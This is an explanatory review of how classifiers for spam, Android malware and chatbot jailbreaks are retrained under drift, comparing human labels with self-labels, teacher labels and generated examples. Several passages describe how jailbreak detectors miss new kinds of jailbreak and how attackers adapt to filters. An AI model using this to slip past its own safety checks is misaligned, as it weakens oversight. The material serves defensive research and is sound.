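# Human-Curated and Self-Generated Training Labels for Classifiers That Face Adversaries

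## Where training labels come from and why classifiers go out of date

A content classifier is a program that decides whether an item belongs to a forbidden class. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, antivirus firms use them to catch malware, and social platforms use them to find posts that break the rules. Companies that run chatbots use them to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give help it would otherwise refuse. Most of these classifiers learn from examples. A developer collects items, labels each one (as "spam" or "not spam", say), and fits the classifier to this training set.

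People who send forbidden items keep changing them to get past the classifier. Spammers reword their messages, malware authors modify their apps, and after some months the training set no longer looks much like the traffic. The developer then needs new labeled examples. People can label them, but this is slow and costs money. The classifier itself or another model can label them in bulk for very little money, but some of those labels will be wrong, and the next version of the classifier will learn from the errors too.

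### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers compute a score, such as a number from 0 (surely harmless) to 1 (surely forbidden), and compare it with a threshold. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) uses the term "soft classifier" for a filter that returns only the score and "hard classifier" for one that returns a yes or no. The operator decides what happens after a "yes". A mail filter moves the message to quarantine, a chatbot company may block the prompt, and a platform may pass the post to a moderator.

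Two things can go wrong. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of forbidden items that it misses, and one minus that figure is the true positive rate, the share it catches. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. The two errors also differ in cost: as Cormack points out, one more advertisement in the inbox is a nuisance, while a lost message from a spouse asking the reader to come home at once could be serious. (He makes an exception for viruses and phishing, where a miss can do real damage.)

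A claim that a detector "catches 98% of attacks" means little by itself, since a detector that flags everything catches 100%. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate at a very low value and compare how many attacks each detector catches at that rate. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreak detectors on ten months of dated prompts. It reported results at a false positive rate of 0.1% because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks in real services, so even a small cut in that rate saves a lot of work.

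### Four sources of labels

A **human label** is a person's judgement that an item is or is not in the forbidden class. It can come from an email user who presses "report spam" on a scam, an analyst who takes an app apart to judge it, or a crowd worker who rates comments for a few cents each. Human labels contain errors. Cormack cites a researcher, Yerazunis, who carefully sorted the same 1,900 emails twice and contradicted himself on 3 of them. Hotmail users who classified a sample of their own mail mislabelled 3% of it.

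A **self-label** is a label that a classifier predicts for a new item and then trains on as if it were correct. Many papers call it a pseudo-label. For example, a mail filter trains on a self-label when it puts a message in the spam folder, nobody objects, and the next round of training counts that message as spam.

A **teacher label** is also applied to an existing item, but by a model other than the one being trained, usually a large language model. The owner of a forum might ask a language model whether each of last month's comments is harassment, then use the answers to train a small classifier that is cheap enough to run on every new comment.

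To make a **generated example**, a developer picks the label first and then has a model write an item to fit it. A bank might ask a language model for 500 text messages like "your card is blocked, click here" and label them all as phishing.

"Model-generated" is a more accurate name than "self-generated" for self-labels, teacher labels and generated examples as a group, because the classifier learns from its own output only with self-labels. Distinguishing the three matters because each introduces different errors. Self-labels repeat the classifier's existing mistakes. Teacher labels carry over another model's mistakes, which the classifier may not already make. A generated example can have the right label but look nothing like what a real attacker would send.

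The boundaries are somewhat blurred. In co-training, two classifiers use different features of the same items, and each trains on the other's predictions. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a form of self-training.

Human labels cost more than self-generated ones, so developers try to choose carefully which items people label. In active learning, an algorithm makes that choice. The idea, according to Settles (2009) in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, is that a learner that chooses its own training data can reach higher accuracy with fewer labels. A common rule is to send people the items the classifier is least certain about. Chen, Ding and Wagner follow this approach in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*. Every month, their system picks a fixed number of new apps (200 in one setting) for analysts to label, and then updates the classifier.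 Under this rule, items that the classifier gets wrong with confidence never reach an analyst, so much of the work in this area is on better measures of uncertainty.

### Three ways for a training set to age

Concept drift is a change over time in the items being classified, or in their correct labels, that makes earlier training data less useful. Three kinds matter for content classifiers.

Harmless traffic changes over time. App developers release updates, and chatbot users ask for new things as they get used to the product. A classifier that wasn't trained on these updates and requests may flag them, so this kind of drift tends to cause false alarms.

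Attacks change too. Some new attacks are variations on old ones, and others are new types. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) treats new types as a special case of drift, in which samples come from previously unknown classes. As attacks drift, classifiers tend to miss more of them.

The policy can also change. If a platform bans gambling advertisements, an advertisement that was previously acceptable becomes forbidden even though its wording hasn't changed.

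In the literature, P(x) is the mix of items and P(y|x) is the right label for a given item. A change only in P(x) is virtual drift, and a change in P(y|x) is real drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) illustrates the difference with a weather model that starts to receive winter data (virtual) and a diagnostic model whose correct answers change after an update in medical knowledge (real). New harmless traffic and new attacks are mostly virtual drift, while a policy change is real drift. Self-labels cannot follow a policy change, because the classifier applies the old rule to new items however often it retrains. Someone has to supply the new rule, by relabelling items or by giving a teacher model different instructions. Piet and colleagues assume that the right label for a given prompt never changes, so their setting excludes this case.

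Classifiers go out of date at very different rates. Chen and colleagues trained an Android malware classifier on one year of apps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of malware caught, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over seven years, a classifier that nobody updated missed 38% of malware on average. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of prompts declined more slowly, with its false negative rate rising from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

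### What an adaptive adversary adds

An adaptive adversary is someone who observes a classifier's decisions and alters their own content to evade it. Spammers, for example, change their messages in response to the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) centred their analysis in *Adversarial Classification* on this behaviour. They argued that ordinary methods for concept drift allow the data to change over time, but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier.

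They modelled the situation as a game. The spammer starts with a message x that the filter flags and looks for the cheapest altered version x′ that the filter lets through. Changing the message has a cost, W(x, x′), since a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. The spammer makes the change only if

W(x, x′) < (value of a message that gets through) − (value of a message that the filter catches).

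The defender then retrains on the altered messages, which changes the easiest way around the filter, and the spammer adapts again. In the basic model, each side knows the other's costs and the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. Real spammers know less, but they can learn some of this by sending test messages and seeing which ones get through.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three characteristics of adversarial drift: only the malicious items change, the change depends on the deployed classifier, and its purpose is to make that classifier fail. They also describe an extreme case, from earlier work by Kantchelian and colleagues, in which attackers know enough about the training data to mimic harmless items perfectly. The two classes then overlap in every feature the classifier uses, so retraining on those features does not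 help, no matter who supplies the labels, and the defender has to find new features.

Some experiments on drift do not include an adaptive adversary. Piet and colleagues collected jailbreaks that changed over the months, but they assume an attacker who either does not know about the detector or does not adapt to it. Good results under that assumption are stronger evidence about drift in general than about an attacker who studies the detector.

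### Self-training, step by step

Self-training is the repeated retraining of a classifier on its own self-labels. The procedure is short:

1. Train a classifier on items with human labels.
2. Run it on new items and record each prediction as a self-label.
3. Keep all the self-labels, or only those where the classifier is confident.
4. Retrain on the human labels plus the self-labels kept so far.
5. Go back to step 2 with the next batch.

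Versions differ most in step 3. In the classic form that Amini and colleagues survey, the developer sets two cut-offs. Items that score above the upper one enter the training set as forbidden, items that score below the lower one enter as harmless, and the rest stay unlabelled for now. Loose cut-offs let in more wrong labels, while very strict ones rely heavily on the confidence score, which may be biased if the original labelled set was small. The developer can also give self-labels less weight than human labels in step 4.

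In classic self-training, the classifier works through a fixed pool of unlabelled items and has to label only some of them at a time. If it labelled the whole pool in the first round, the retrained version would perform just like the original. Labelling everything is more reasonable for a live service, which gets new items every week, and Piet and colleagues do this in their main experiment.

Self-training relies on the assumption that items close together usually belong to the same class and that few items lie near the border between classes. If this holds, a classifier can follow a drifting cluster of attacks, but an adversary who disguises attacks as ordinary traffic is trying to make the assumption false.

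### What the errors do to the next training set

To estimate how many wrong labels to expect, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 items, of which 0.5% are forbidden. Its classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a true positive rate of 95.8%, as Piet and colleagues measured for a jailbreak detector trained on the first month of data and never retrained.

| | Self-label "forbidden" | Self-label "harmless" |
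|---|---|---|
| Forbidden items (5,000) | 4,790 | 210 |
| Harmless items (995,000) | 995 | 994,005 |

The classifier labels about 99.9% of all items correctly. But only about 83% of the 5,785 items it labels forbidden are actually forbidden, because even a tiny error rate on 995,000 harmless items produces many false alarms. At a looser threshold, with a false positive rate of 1%, the same detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks. Here that would mean 110 more catches and 8,955 more false alarms, so only a third of the "forbidden" self-labels would be correct.

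The share of forbidden items matters just as much. The dataset of Piet and colleagues contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, so about one prompt in six is a jailbreak. With that share, the same error rates would make more than 99% of the "forbidden" self-labels correct. A service where attacks are rare would start with a much larger share of wrong "forbidden" labels.

The 210 missed attacks enter the training set labeled as harmless. They are few compared with the 994,005 correct labels, but they are not a random sample of attacks. The classifier gives high scores to items that resemble the forbidden items it was trained on, so it is likely to miss the attacks that resemble them least, which are often the newest. Some misses will just be borderline cases of a familiar type. Piet and colleagues tested their self-trained detector on two kinds of machine-written jailbreak absent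 from its training data. Among prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that an earlier malware detection method often mistook new families for harmless apps.

Whether a classifier improves by retraining on its own labels depends on how much of a new attack it already catches. If 100 copies of a new jailbreak arrive in one week and the classifier flags 90 of them, it retrains on 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, and will probably catch more the next week. If it flags only 12, it retrains on 88 copies marked as harmless, and will probably catch fewer. A confidence cut-off keeps out wrong labels near the threshold, but not those for a new attack that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

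Amini and colleagues call the accumulation of such mistakes a snowball effect. Security researchers usually call it self-poisoning, a decline that can happen without an attacker. Chen and colleagues mention that it quickly affected DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector trained on its own labels.

Data poisoning, by contrast, is deliberate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which the adversary alters an item to fool a model that has already been trained. The distinction is less clear when a classifier retrains on its own traffic, because a message sent to evade the filter today can become a training example next week. Attackers can also influence the training data by filing user reports.

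Every source of labels can therefore go wrong, and how badly depends on how fast drift occurs, how rare attacks are and how the opponent reacts. Experiments and deployed systems in spam filtering, malware detection, jailbreak detection and content moderation each give partial evidence about the conditions under which each label source keeps a classifier accurate.

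## Email spam filters trained on their own decisions

Researchers first tested self-labels on a large scale in email, mostly between 2005 and 2012. They wanted filters that could learn without users' corrections, because users make so few. *Personal Email Spam Filtering with Minimal User Interaction* (Mojdeh, 2012) notes that people tend to delete spam rather than report it and rarely search the junk folder for lost mail.

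### Auto-learning in SpamAssassin

SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter, runs many tests on each message, such as looking for patterns in the text and checking the sender against blacklists. Each test that matches changes the message's score, and the filter marks high-scoring messages as spam. One component is a naive Bayes classifier, which learns from past mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages. Auto-learning gives this classifier new training examples while the filter runs, without anyone labelling them.

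By default, a message that scores below 0.1 becomes an example of legitimate mail, and a message that scores above 12 becomes an example of spam. The classifier is not trained on messages in between. To become a spam example, a message must also score at least 3 points from its headers and at least 3 from its body. Administrators can lift this requirement for a rule they consider extremely safe.

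The score that sets the training label often differs from the score that decides where the message goes. SpamAssassin excludes points from the naive Bayes classifier, and points that depend on a user's configuration, from the score for the training label. This is probably meant to prevent a feedback loop. Suppose the classifier has wrongly learned that the word "invoice" indicates spam, and a real invoice gets 9 points from the other tests. If the classifier could add 4 points, the invoice would pass the threshold of 12, enter the training set as spam and strengthen the original mistake.

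Mojdeh describes auto-learning as self-training. That is true of the program as a whole, but the classifier within it gets its labels from the program's other tests, so the labels are closer to teacher labels, with a set of rules as the teacher. This protects the classifier from its own mistakes, but it can still learn from the rules' mistakes. For example, a new kind of spam that triggers no rule can score below 0.1 and enter the training set as legitimate mail.

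### A competition that self-training won

Spam researchers usually compare filters by (1−AUC)%, where AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of spam a filter catches against the share of legitimate mail it wrongly flags, at every threshold. (1−AUC)% is the chance, in percent, that the filter gives a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message. Random guessing gives a value of 50, and a value of 0.01 means the filter ranks one pair in 10,000 wrongly.

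The 2006 ECML/PKDD machine learning conference held a spam filtering challenge with two tasks. In the first, entrants received 4,000 labelled messages from public sources and had to classify three users' inboxes of 2,500 messages each, with no labels from those users. The second provided only about 100 labelled messages for 15 smaller inboxes. Entrants could also train on the unlabelled inboxes, and the best did. The winners scored about 5 on both tasks, where lower is better, while baseline filters that used only the labelled mail scored about 15.

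Gordon Cormack's winning entry in the second task was a form of self-training. It first labelled every message in the inboxes using logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each text feature. A second classifier then trained on the labelled messages and relabelled the inbox messages in order of their scores. The procedure repeated this pass five times and averaged the results.

The challenge may have favoured such methods. Pfahringer, who describes a successful entry in *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, remarks that the organisers set up both tasks in a way that especially encouraged using unlabelled data.

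### The same idea on more realistic mail

Mojdeh and Cormack (2008), in *Semi-supervised spam filtering*, tried to reproduce the result on mail from the Spam Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) and found the opposite. TREC used whole messages in the order they arrived. Its basic test simulated an ideal user who corrects every error immediately. Real users report fewer errors, and later, so TREC also ran a test with delayed feedback, according to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007).

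The main experiment, which Mojdeh describes in full, used 75,419 messages that reached one mail server between April and July 2007. The filters trained on the first 10,000 messages, which had correct labels. They then classified six later batches of 10,000 messages each and received no further labels.

Mojdeh and Cormack compared three filters. The compression model builds one statistical model of spam and another of legitimate mail, and assigns a message to the class whose model compresses it better. Logistic regression works as described above, with each four-character sequence as a feature. The support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

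Each filter had a version that also learned from the unlabelled mail. The first two versions used self-training. The third used a transductive support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide gap between it and the nearest messages, both labelled and unlabelled. This method needs an estimate of the share of unlabelled mail that is spam, and by default it uses the share in the labelled mail.

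Two further experiments used labelled mail that was less like the mail the filters had to classify. In one, the filters trained on some users' messages and classified other users' messages from the same server. In the other, they trained on 10,000 messages from a 2005 collection, built around the mail of employees at the energy company Enron, and classified the 2007 mail.

The table gives (1−AUC)% for each filter, first with labelled mail only and then with unlabelled mail added. Lower is better. The figures in brackets show what the transductive machine would have scored if given the true share of spam.

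| Filter | Later mail, same server | Other users' mail | Mail from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression model | 0.016 → 0.090 | 2.17 → 9.97 | 14.9 → 49.1 |
| Logistic regression | 0.049 → 0.046 | 1.00 → 10.72 | 17.8 → 43.0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.030 → 0.230 (0.053) | 1.06 → 24.3 (1.89) | 23.5 → 13.1 (10.3) |

Unlabelled mail made the filter worse in seven of the nine comparisons. On later mail from the same server, the compression model started out extremely accurate, so nearly all of its self-labels must have been correct, yet its error still grew more than fivefold. A good starting point therefore did not guarantee that self-training would be safe. The outcome was much worse when the starting point was poor, as it was across collections, where the self-trained compression model ended up at 49.1, almost the same as guessing.

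As in Piet and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, no adversary adapted to the filters under test. The messages were prerecorded, and the spammers who sent them were reacting to the filters in use in 2007.

### Why the results reversed

Mojdeh gives only a partial explanation. The ECML/PKDD organisers had balanced the labelled mail by hand so that exactly half was spam. They took the spam from blacklisted servers and the legitimate mail from newsletters and a public research collection, so the labelled mail looked quite different from the personal inboxes in the test. Unlabelled mail clearly helped in only one TREC experiment, the support vector machine across collections, which was also where the labelled mail differed most from the test mail.

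A filter trained on such unfamiliar mail can learn a lot from the test inbox, including which words its owner normally receives. When the labelled mail comes from the same server a few weeks earlier, the filter has already learned most of this, so wrong self-labels can do more harm than correct ones can do good. This explanation fits the support vector machine's results, but not why self-training failed so badly across collections after winning at ECML/PKDD.

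The share of spam explains some of the rest. Given the true share, the transductive machine would have scored 1.89 instead of 24.3 on other users' mail. The default share of one half was already right for the ECML/PKDD data, but in a live service the share changes, and nobody knows it exactly without labelling a sample. Even with the true share, the machine did worse than its ordinary version in two of the three experiments.

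Mojdeh also could not run every filter on both datasets, because the challenge had released only word counts, and the compression model and logistic regression needed the original text. She reran the support vector machine on the challenge data, where unlabelled mail improved its average score from 20.6 to 14.0. This confirms the direction of the original result, but both scores are far too poor for a working filter.

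Unlabelled mail also helped when there were hardly any labels. In another experiment, Mojdeh gave filters between 2 and 32 labelled messages and had them classify 900 messages from the same stretch of mail. Her method linked similar messages and spread the labels along the links. With 4 to 32 labels, it usually made fewer errors than a support vector machine. On one of the two collections, it still misclassified up to about 15% of messages, so it is mainly useful for starting a filter on a new mailbox.

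### What continued human labelling adds

On the 2007 mail, the compression model scored 0.007 with full feedback, meaning that every message was immediately corrected. It scored 0.016 when labels stopped after the first 10,000 messages and the filter was left unchanged, and 0.090 when it then trained on its own labels. Logistic regression scored 0.040 with full feedback. The comparison is approximate because only the full-feedback runs updated the filter after every message. Drift over these three months was mild, and leaving the compression model unchanged harmed its performance much less than letting it learn from its own labels.

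Labelling every message is unrealistic, so TREC 2007 also had an active learning task. *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, by Sculley and Wachman, describes their entry, a support vector machine that could request at most 1,000 labels, about one for every 75 messages. It requested a label whenever a message fell close to the boundary between spam and legitimate mail.

They tried three configurations. The best one scored 0.0144 on the active task. The same configuration scored 0.0225 with 10,000 labels at the start and none afterwards, and 0.0103 with a label for every message. A thousand well-chosen labels were thus worth more than ten times as many from the beginning of the stream. (The best scores by any of the three configurations were 0.0214 with early labels only and 0.0093 with full feedback.)

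The score depended heavily on which messages were labelled. The same filter scored 0.1105 with labels for the first 1,000 messages and 2.95 with labels for 1,000 messages picked at random. Random selection probably did so badly because the labels arrived slowly, which left the filter almost untrained for the early part of the test. The cut-off also mattered. In the other two configurations, too few messages fell close enough to the boundary, so part of the quota went unused, and the scores were between 0.04 and 0.05.

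Labels from one group of users helped much less in filtering other users' mail. Sculley and Wachman also trained this filter on about 30,000 messages from a subset of users. It scored 0.019 on those users' mail and 1.75 on everyone else's. More labels do not make up for differences in the mail people receive. Self-training also failed to repair this kind of mismatch in Mojdeh's experiments.

### Honest mistakes by users

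All of these results assume that the human labels are correct, apart from some errors in TREC's own reference labels. Ordinary users are less reliable. Cormack cites a 3% error rate among Hotmail users, which is at the low end. Based on earlier studies, Mojdeh puts the typical rate at 5% or more.

Some conflicting labels come from carelessness and others from real disagreement. A shop's weekly newsletter may be welcome to one customer and spam to another who forgot signing up. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studied such messages in a large collection of real mail and concluded that even an optimal filter will do badly on them unless it accounts for each user's preferences. Adding a simple model of those preferences to a global filter caught up to 40% more spam. SpamOrHam, a website where volunteers judged messages from TREC's 2005 collection, let visitors choose "This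 is Spam", "This is Ham" (legitimate mail) or "I'm not sure" (Virus Bulletin, 2006).

Wrong labels can do a surprising amount of damage to a filter that updates after every message. Logistic regression, as Mojdeh implements it, changes its weights w after each label by the rule

w ← w + δ(c − p)x

where x lists the features in the message, p is the filter's estimate of the probability of spam, c is 1 if the label is "spam" and 0 if it is "legitimate", and δ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Suppose p is 0.99 for an obvious scam. A correct label moves the weights by 0.01δ for each feature. If the user clicks the wrong button, the weights move by 0.99δ in the wrong direction, and it takes many correct labels to undo that.

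Under this rule, a self-label always matches the filter's own prediction, so no step exceeds 0.5δ. Self-labels instead do harm by making the filter more confident in its existing predictions at every step.

Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tested how well leading filters perform when labels are mistaken, inconsistent or malicious. They found that such labels can harm or completely break filters that perform almost perfectly with correct ones, including recent TREC winners. Mojdeh identifies logistic regression and support vector machines as vulnerable, and treats naive Bayes and the compression model as more tolerant of noise.

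The usual correction is to reduce the influence of each label. For logistic regression, Mojdeh lowered the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.0005. For the support vector machine, she lowered the penalty for misclassifying a training message from 100 to 0.5, so that the boundary no longer fits every odd label. Sculley and Cormack found that their modifications worked when they had flipped labels at random, but that the natural errors of real users remained difficult to handle.

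The difference probably comes from which messages are mislabelled. Random errors affect all kinds of mail, so the correct labels on similar messages outweigh them. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* showed that real labelling errors can depend heavily on content. If many users report newsletters they once signed up for, the filter learns that newsletters are spam and cannot distinguish this from a correct pattern. Using a classifier's own confidence to find suspicious labels helps to some extent, since it tends to pick out the messages that people are likely to mislabel.

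### Labels from someone else's filter

If users mislabel about 5% of their mail, labels from a commercial filter with a similar error rate might be able to replace theirs. Mojdeh tested this by training personal filters only on teacher labels, in this case the decisions of a global filter that serves many users.

She expected the outcome to depend on the kind of mistakes the teacher made. If the mistakes had no pattern the personal filter could detect, the filter would average them out and become more accurate than its teacher. If they followed a pattern in the text, the filter would learn to repeat them.

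The experiments used three teachers. Cloudmark, a commercial plug-in, compared messages with fingerprints of spam that other users had reported. It classified 123,100 messages from a live contest at the 2008 Conference on Email and Anti-Spam. Gmail and SpamAssassin (without its naive Bayes component) classified 266,424 messages that one person received over eight months. The table shows the share of spam that each filter missed at the threshold that matched the teacher's false positive rate. The last column shows results for logistic regression trained on human labels for about 1% of messages.

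| Teacher (false positive rate) | Teacher itself | Naive Bayes | Compression model | Logistic regression | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudmark (0.63%) | 6.64% | 0.29% | 3.07% | 5.98% | 0.04% |
| Gmail (4.24%) | 0.81% | 0.14% | 0.07% | 1.03% | 0.04% |
| SpamAssassin (0.25%) | 16.70% | 18.86% | 23.20% | 31.36% | 0.65% |

A naive Bayes filter trained only on Cloudmark's labels missed less than a twentieth as much spam as Cloudmark did. Cloudmark misses a message when nobody has reported it yet or when its fingerprint doesn't match, and neither depends much on the wording. A personal filter that uses the text can catch the missed message because it resembles hundreds of others that Cloudmark caught. Logistic regression gained little from the same labels. Mojdeh attributes this to how well it finds whatever features predict the label, including those that predict Cloudmark's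 errors.

The Gmail comparison may understate how well Gmail usually filters mail. Gmail put more than 4% of this person's legitimate mail in the spam folder, a rate few people would accept. The messages were also forwarded to Gmail, which may have hidden some of the sender information that Gmail normally uses.

With SpamAssassin as the teacher, every personal filter did worse than the teacher alone. SpamAssassin's rules use some of the same text as the personal filters, so its mistakes were probably easier to copy, and it made many more of them. But when Mojdeh added the naive Bayes score to SpamAssassin's own, the combination missed 9.13% of spam, down from 16.70%. This resembles auto-learning, in which a classifier learns from the rules and its output is then combined with theirs, except that Mojdeh's classifier learned from every message, not only those with extreme scores.

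A small study of seven Gmail users gave a similar result. A compression model trained on each user's past month of mail, treating the inbox as legitimate and the spam folder as spam. At the same false positive rate as Gmail for each user, the model missed an average of 5.6% of spam, compared with Gmail's 12.0%. It missed less spam for all seven users, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them individually. To establish the correct labels, the users judged the messages on which the two filters disagreed, plus enough random ones to bring the total to 300. A mistake the model had copied from Gmail would be detected only if the message was among the random ones, so the true miss rates of both filters may have been higher.

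## Android malware detectors that label new apps themselves

The spam experiments covered only a few months of mail, but malware researchers have collections of dated apps that span up to seven years, long enough for a detector to go badly out of date. They also have a stronger reason to avoid human labels, because most people recognise spam in seconds, while a malware analyst can review only about 80 samples a day, according to a figure cited in *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026).

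Most detectors in this section use static features, which a program can extract from an app without running it. These features include the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Researchers group related malware into families. A new variant of a known family usually shares many features with older variants, but apps from a new family may have little in common with anything in the training set.

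### Five models that vote

The designers of DroidEvolver (2019) wanted an Android malware detector that would need no human labels after its initial training. They used five linear models, which add up feature weights as the logistic regression spam filters do. In the example below, a positive total means malware and a negative one means harmless. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024), in *MORPH*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly like this:

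1. Train all five models on apps with known labels.
2. Run the models on a new app and compute a weighted sum of their scores. The result is the app's self-label.
3. Compare each model's own prediction with the self-label. A model that disagrees counts as ageing, and its prediction is excluded.
4. Update the ageing models on this app, with the self-label as the correct answer.

This works if the models go out of date at different times, so that those still up to date can correct the others. It fails if most of them make the same mistake. Suppose five equally weighted models give an app from a new malware family scores of 0.4, −0.3, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.6. The sum is −1.2, so the self-label is "harmless". Only the first model was right, but the procedure treats it as ageing and trains it on the wrong label. After that, all five models may label similar apps harmless.

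### How DroidEvolver collapsed

*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) retested DroidEvolver after removing several sources of bias from the original evaluation. One was an unrealistic ratio of harmless apps to malware, according to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025). In the new test, the detector soon began to poison itself and its performance fell sharply. Kan and colleagues traced this to flaws in how DroidEvolver produced its self-labels and trained on them.

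As with jailbreaks, the rarer malware is, the larger the share of "malware" self-labels that are wrong. A test with a higher proportion of malware than an app store therefore makes these self-labels look more reliable than they would be in the store.

Kan and colleagues proposed a revised version, DroidEvolver++. According to *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026), it refines how self-labels are produced, makes them more stable and adapts the detection thresholds. Its settings include the size of a buffer of apps, the ratio of malware to harmless apps, and the threshold at which a model counts as ageing. Kan and colleagues also tested how well the update procedure works with different amounts of wrong self-labels, and recommended filtering out low-quality ones. They still considered self-labels promising where analysts are scarce,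 but warned that a careless update procedure can have catastrophic effects.

The revised version did poorly in the later MORPH experiments, with an average F1 score of 23.3% on Android apps from 2020 and 2021. Updating the models on their self-labels lowered the score by 2.65% compared with not updating them, so most of the weakness came from the linear models themselves, which performed badly under drift.

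Alam and colleagues later tuned DroidEvolver++ for a similar set of apps and measured a false positive rate of 7.84% and a false negative rate of 47.1%. Only about 4% of the test apps were malware. At those average rates, roughly four in five of its "malware" predictions would be wrong, so using them as training labels would mostly train the detector to flag harmless apps.

### Separate rules for each class

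Later methods filter self-labels more carefully, with a different rule for each class. Malware authors change their apps to look harmless, but developers of ordinary apps have no reason to make theirs look malicious. A "malware" prediction is therefore often right even when the classifier is unsure, while an uncertain "harmless" prediction may well be wrong.

MORPH was an early neural-network method built on this difference. Each month, it randomly samples apps whose predicted probability of being malware is above 0.6, then adds an equal number of the apps it most confidently predicts to be harmless. It keeps the original labelled apps in every round of training. MORPH averaged an F1 score of 53.8%, compared with 23.3% for DroidEvolver++ in the same test. Much of that gap comes from the stronger neural network, since adaptation improved MORPH's F1 by only 4.07% on average. Alam and colleagues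 still observed slight self-poisoning towards the end of the test.

ADAPT develops the same idea further and works with several kinds of classifier. It starts from apps with known labels and repeats four steps every month.

**Select self-labels.** ADAPT has one confidence threshold for malware and another for harmless apps. It adjusts each threshold with the formula

new threshold = λ × (mean confidence this month) + (1 − λ) × (base threshold)

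where the mean covers all new apps that the classifier assigns to that class and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the threshold reacts. Suppose the base threshold for malware is 0.70 and λ is 0.5. If the classifier's "malware" predictions have a mean confidence of 0.90, the new threshold is 0.80. If drift lowers the mean to 0.76, the threshold falls to 0.73, and less typical malware can enter the training set. On one Android dataset, the best base thresholds were between 0.63 and 0.70 for malware and between 0.96 and 0.98 for harmless apps.

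ADAPT creates variants of training items by replacing some of their features with values from other items of the same class. It keeps a variant only if the current classifier still gives it the original item's label. The variants need not correspond to programs that could run.

Mixup combines the features and labels of two training items. A blend of 70% malware and 30% harmless app gets the label 0.7, or the label of the larger part if the classifier cannot use fractions. Training on these blends makes the classifier less overconfident, so its confidence becomes a better guide to which self-labels are correct.

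Retraining uses the original labelled apps, this month's self-labelled apps, and the variants and blends. It leaves out self-labels from earlier months, although those labels affect the classifier that labels the next batch.

### ADAPT compared with true labels

Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT on five datasets. One contains Android apps from 2019 to 2021, taken from AndroZoo, a large public archive. Another, APIGraph, contains Android apps from 2012 to 2018, and its features merge similar system functions, which makes them less sensitive to drift. BODMAS and EMBER contain Windows programs, and the fifth dataset contains PDF files collected over several weeks in 2012.

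The table shows average F1 scores over the test period, in percent. All figures are for XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, except those for DroidEvolver++. The last column shows scores from retraining with the correct label for every new item.

| Dataset | Never updated | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
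| APIGraph | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| BODMAS | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

On the Windows and PDF data, the classifier's performance barely declined without updates, so updating could help little, whatever the labels. The Android data drifted much more, and ADAPT recovered about half of the difference between no updating and updating with true labels on AndroZoo, and about a third on APIGraph. The comparison slightly favours ADAPT because the classifier with true labels did not use variants or blends, which probably explains how ADAPT could beat true labels on EMBER.

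After the updates, the AndroZoo detector still missed 56.6% of malware, down from 65.6%. On APIGraph, the share missed fell from 42.7% to 22.2%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%. At these rates, the detector would catch roughly 2,800 more malicious apps across the whole test set and raise roughly 2,300 more false alarms. A neural network with ADAPT did better on APIGraph, with an F1 score of 76.8% and fewer false alarms than before the updates.

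Because the threshold for malware was low, harmless apps were added to the training set as malware much more often than malware was added as harmless, especially after the fourth year. XGBoost with ADAPT had an average F1 score of 83.7% over the first year of the APIGraph test, compared with 73.2% over the full five and a half years. Insomnia, an earlier method based on co-training, remained fairly stable for two years and then declined sharply. Self-labels can thus keep a detector useful for a year or two while correct labels are delayed, but the errors eventually build up.

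Separate thresholds contributed to the gains. When Alam and colleagues replaced them with a single strict threshold and reran the first six months of the APIGraph test, the neural network's false negative rate rose from 21.4% to 25.1%, because the unfamiliar malware no longer reached the training set. XGBoost's rate rose less, from 16.0% to 16.8%.

### A foothold in each new family

Self-training works on a new malware family only if the classifier already recognises some of its members. In the MORPH experiments, EMBER had about 100 times as many malicious samples per month as AndroZoo. With that many variants of a new family, a few will probably resemble older malware closely enough for the classifier to detect them, and training on those can help it recognise the rest. On AndroZoo, fewer than half of the malware families in the training data had at least five samples, so a detector often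 had no recognisable variants to learn from.

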